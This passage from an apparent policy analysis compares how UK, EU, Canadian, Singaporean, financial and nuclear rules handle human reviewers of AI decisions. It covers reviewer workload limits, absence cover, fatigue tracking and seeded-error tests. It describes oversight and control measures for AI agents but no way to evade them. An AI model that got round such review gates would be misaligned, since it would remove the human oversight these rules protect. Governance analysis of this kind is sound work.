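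The UK law is binding, but the guidance is the regulator's interpretation of it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the March text as a consultation draft. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which isn't likely to take effect before 2027. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicts that the code will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account.

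### Absent reviewers in Canada, Singapore and UK finance

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. It sorts systems into four levels by likely impact. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have a contingency plan or backup in case the automated system is unavailable.

That plan keeps decisions going when the system fails, but the invented office also needs a plan for when its reviewers are ill. The directive requires departments to train staff to review and oversee the system, but its contingency clause doesn't mention reviewers.

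Singapore addresses reviewer absence directly, but only as advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The government's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the framework as guidance. Denying by default works better for payments than for emergency freezes, as the bank account example showed.

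The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own approval points, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA also tries to limit reviewer fatigue. It suggests sending reviewers short requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs, and having them write down their reasons for both approving and rejecting high-risk actions. Asking for reasons either way keeps approval from becoming the easier option.

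To detect fatigue, the framework recommends tracking how often reviewers override the system, how fast they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from other reviewers'. It sets no thresholds for these measures. Like Claude Code's approval rate, they are hard to interpret without seeded errors.

The ICO may push organisations towards more approval steps. In October 2026 it asked for evidence on AI agents and set out its current expectations, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises. The ICO expects approval thresholds to match the risk. It accepts that extra prompts and approval steps to keep people informed may add "friction", but suggests the law may require them. Interrupting the same person at each step could worsen the fatigue that IMDA warns about.

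The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires banks, insurers and some other firms to identify the people and technology they need to deliver each important service. The firms must also set a limit on tolerable disruption and test whether they could stay within it. FCA guidance lists the unavailability of key people as a scenario to consider. A bank that relies on staff to release payments blocked by an AI system would probably have to include those staff among the people it identifies. But the rules don't mention AI reviewers or require a named deputy for each one.

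### A workload limit without a number

The August 2026 report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a separate maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, but leaves the numbers to the organisation.

The report's advice on testing suggests how an office could set a daily limit on letters per reviewer. The organisation first establishes the right answers for a set of past cases, with plenty of time and resources. Then it checks how many of the faults reviewers catch at their normal workload. Suppose the office's reviewers catch 90 of 100 known faults with unlimited time, 80 at 32 letters a day and 55 at 50 letters a day. A limit of about 32 would then be reasonable, which is also how many letters a reviewer can check in six and a half hours at 12 minutes each.

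The proposal has no legal force. Its five authors work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the work. The report makes no policy recommendations and states that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

### Numbers in the nuclear control room

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets minimum staffing for US nuclear plants. A plant with one reactor must have two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on site for every shift while the reactor is running, and one of each when it is shut down. Two running reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

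The NRC's standard technical specifications, a model for the conditions in each nuclear plant's licence, let a crew fall below the minimum size for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent. The plant must act immediately to restore the full crew. Other NRC rules limit operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and require them to pass an operating test every year.

Even these rules don't limit how many alarms or decisions one operator may handle. They require enough qualified people to be present, but AI review needs more than that.

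| Text | Standing | Time or workload | Competence and authority | Checks that review works | Cover for absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Silent; two people for biometric matches | Required | No test of reviewers | Silent |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Binding; the 2018 guidelines are advice | Silent | In the guidelines | Silent | Silent |
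| UK data protection law and ICO draft | Law binding, guidance in draft | A month to act on a challenge; silent on workload | In the draft | Track changed decisions | Silent |
| Canada's directive | Binding on federal departments | Silent | Training required; a person decides at the top two levels | Monitors the system's outcomes | Covers a failed system, not an absent reviewer |
| IMDA framework | Advice | Track response times; no limit | Recommended | Audit overrides and outliers | Deny by default |
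| FCA resilience rules | Binding on some financial firms, with guidance | No limit per reviewer | Not specific to AI review | Test services against disruption | Guidance says to consider losing key people |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Advice | Set a maximum load; no number | Authority to stop or reverse actions | Seeded errors | Add reviewers or slow the system when overloaded |
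| 10 CFR 50.54(m) | Binding on US nuclear plants | Minimum crew; no limit on decisions | NRC licence | Separate rules require yearly tests | Minimum applies every shift |

### Should the law set numbers for AI review?

An inspector can check a number against a roster or a log, but people can dispute what "meaningful" and "necessary support" require. A number is also harder to weaken under pressure. A legal minimum would have forced the invented office, on the day its review was thin, to find more people, hold back letters or break the law openly. Reviewers could also cite the minimum when a manager asked them to hurry.

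A fixed cap is hard to apply to AI outputs because they vary far more than reactor crews do. A cap of 32 outputs a day would suit the office's average letter, but 32 of its thick files, at 40 minutes each, would take about 21 hours. The same cap would stop some programmers partway through a single session with a coding agent. Reviewers could also meet a minimum review time by leaving a file open while they did something else.

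A legal cap on alerts per investigator might reduce review if banks could still choose their own cut-offs, because a bank like U.S. Bank would have one more reason to suppress alerts.

Fixed numbers can also go out of date. The nuclear table covers sites with up to three reactors, but the company NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single control room. In 2021, the NRC accepted a crew of three licensed operators for that plant, after NuScale justified the number with its own design and tests.

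For AI review, a similar approach seems better than one national number. The law could require each organisation to set its own workload limit, support it with tests of what errors reviewers catch, and slow the system down when work exceeds the limit. Fixed numbers would still suit narrow tasks such as checking a biometric match. An inspector visiting the benefits office could compare its limit of 32 letters with its logs, then ask for the results of the seeded-error tests used to support that limit.
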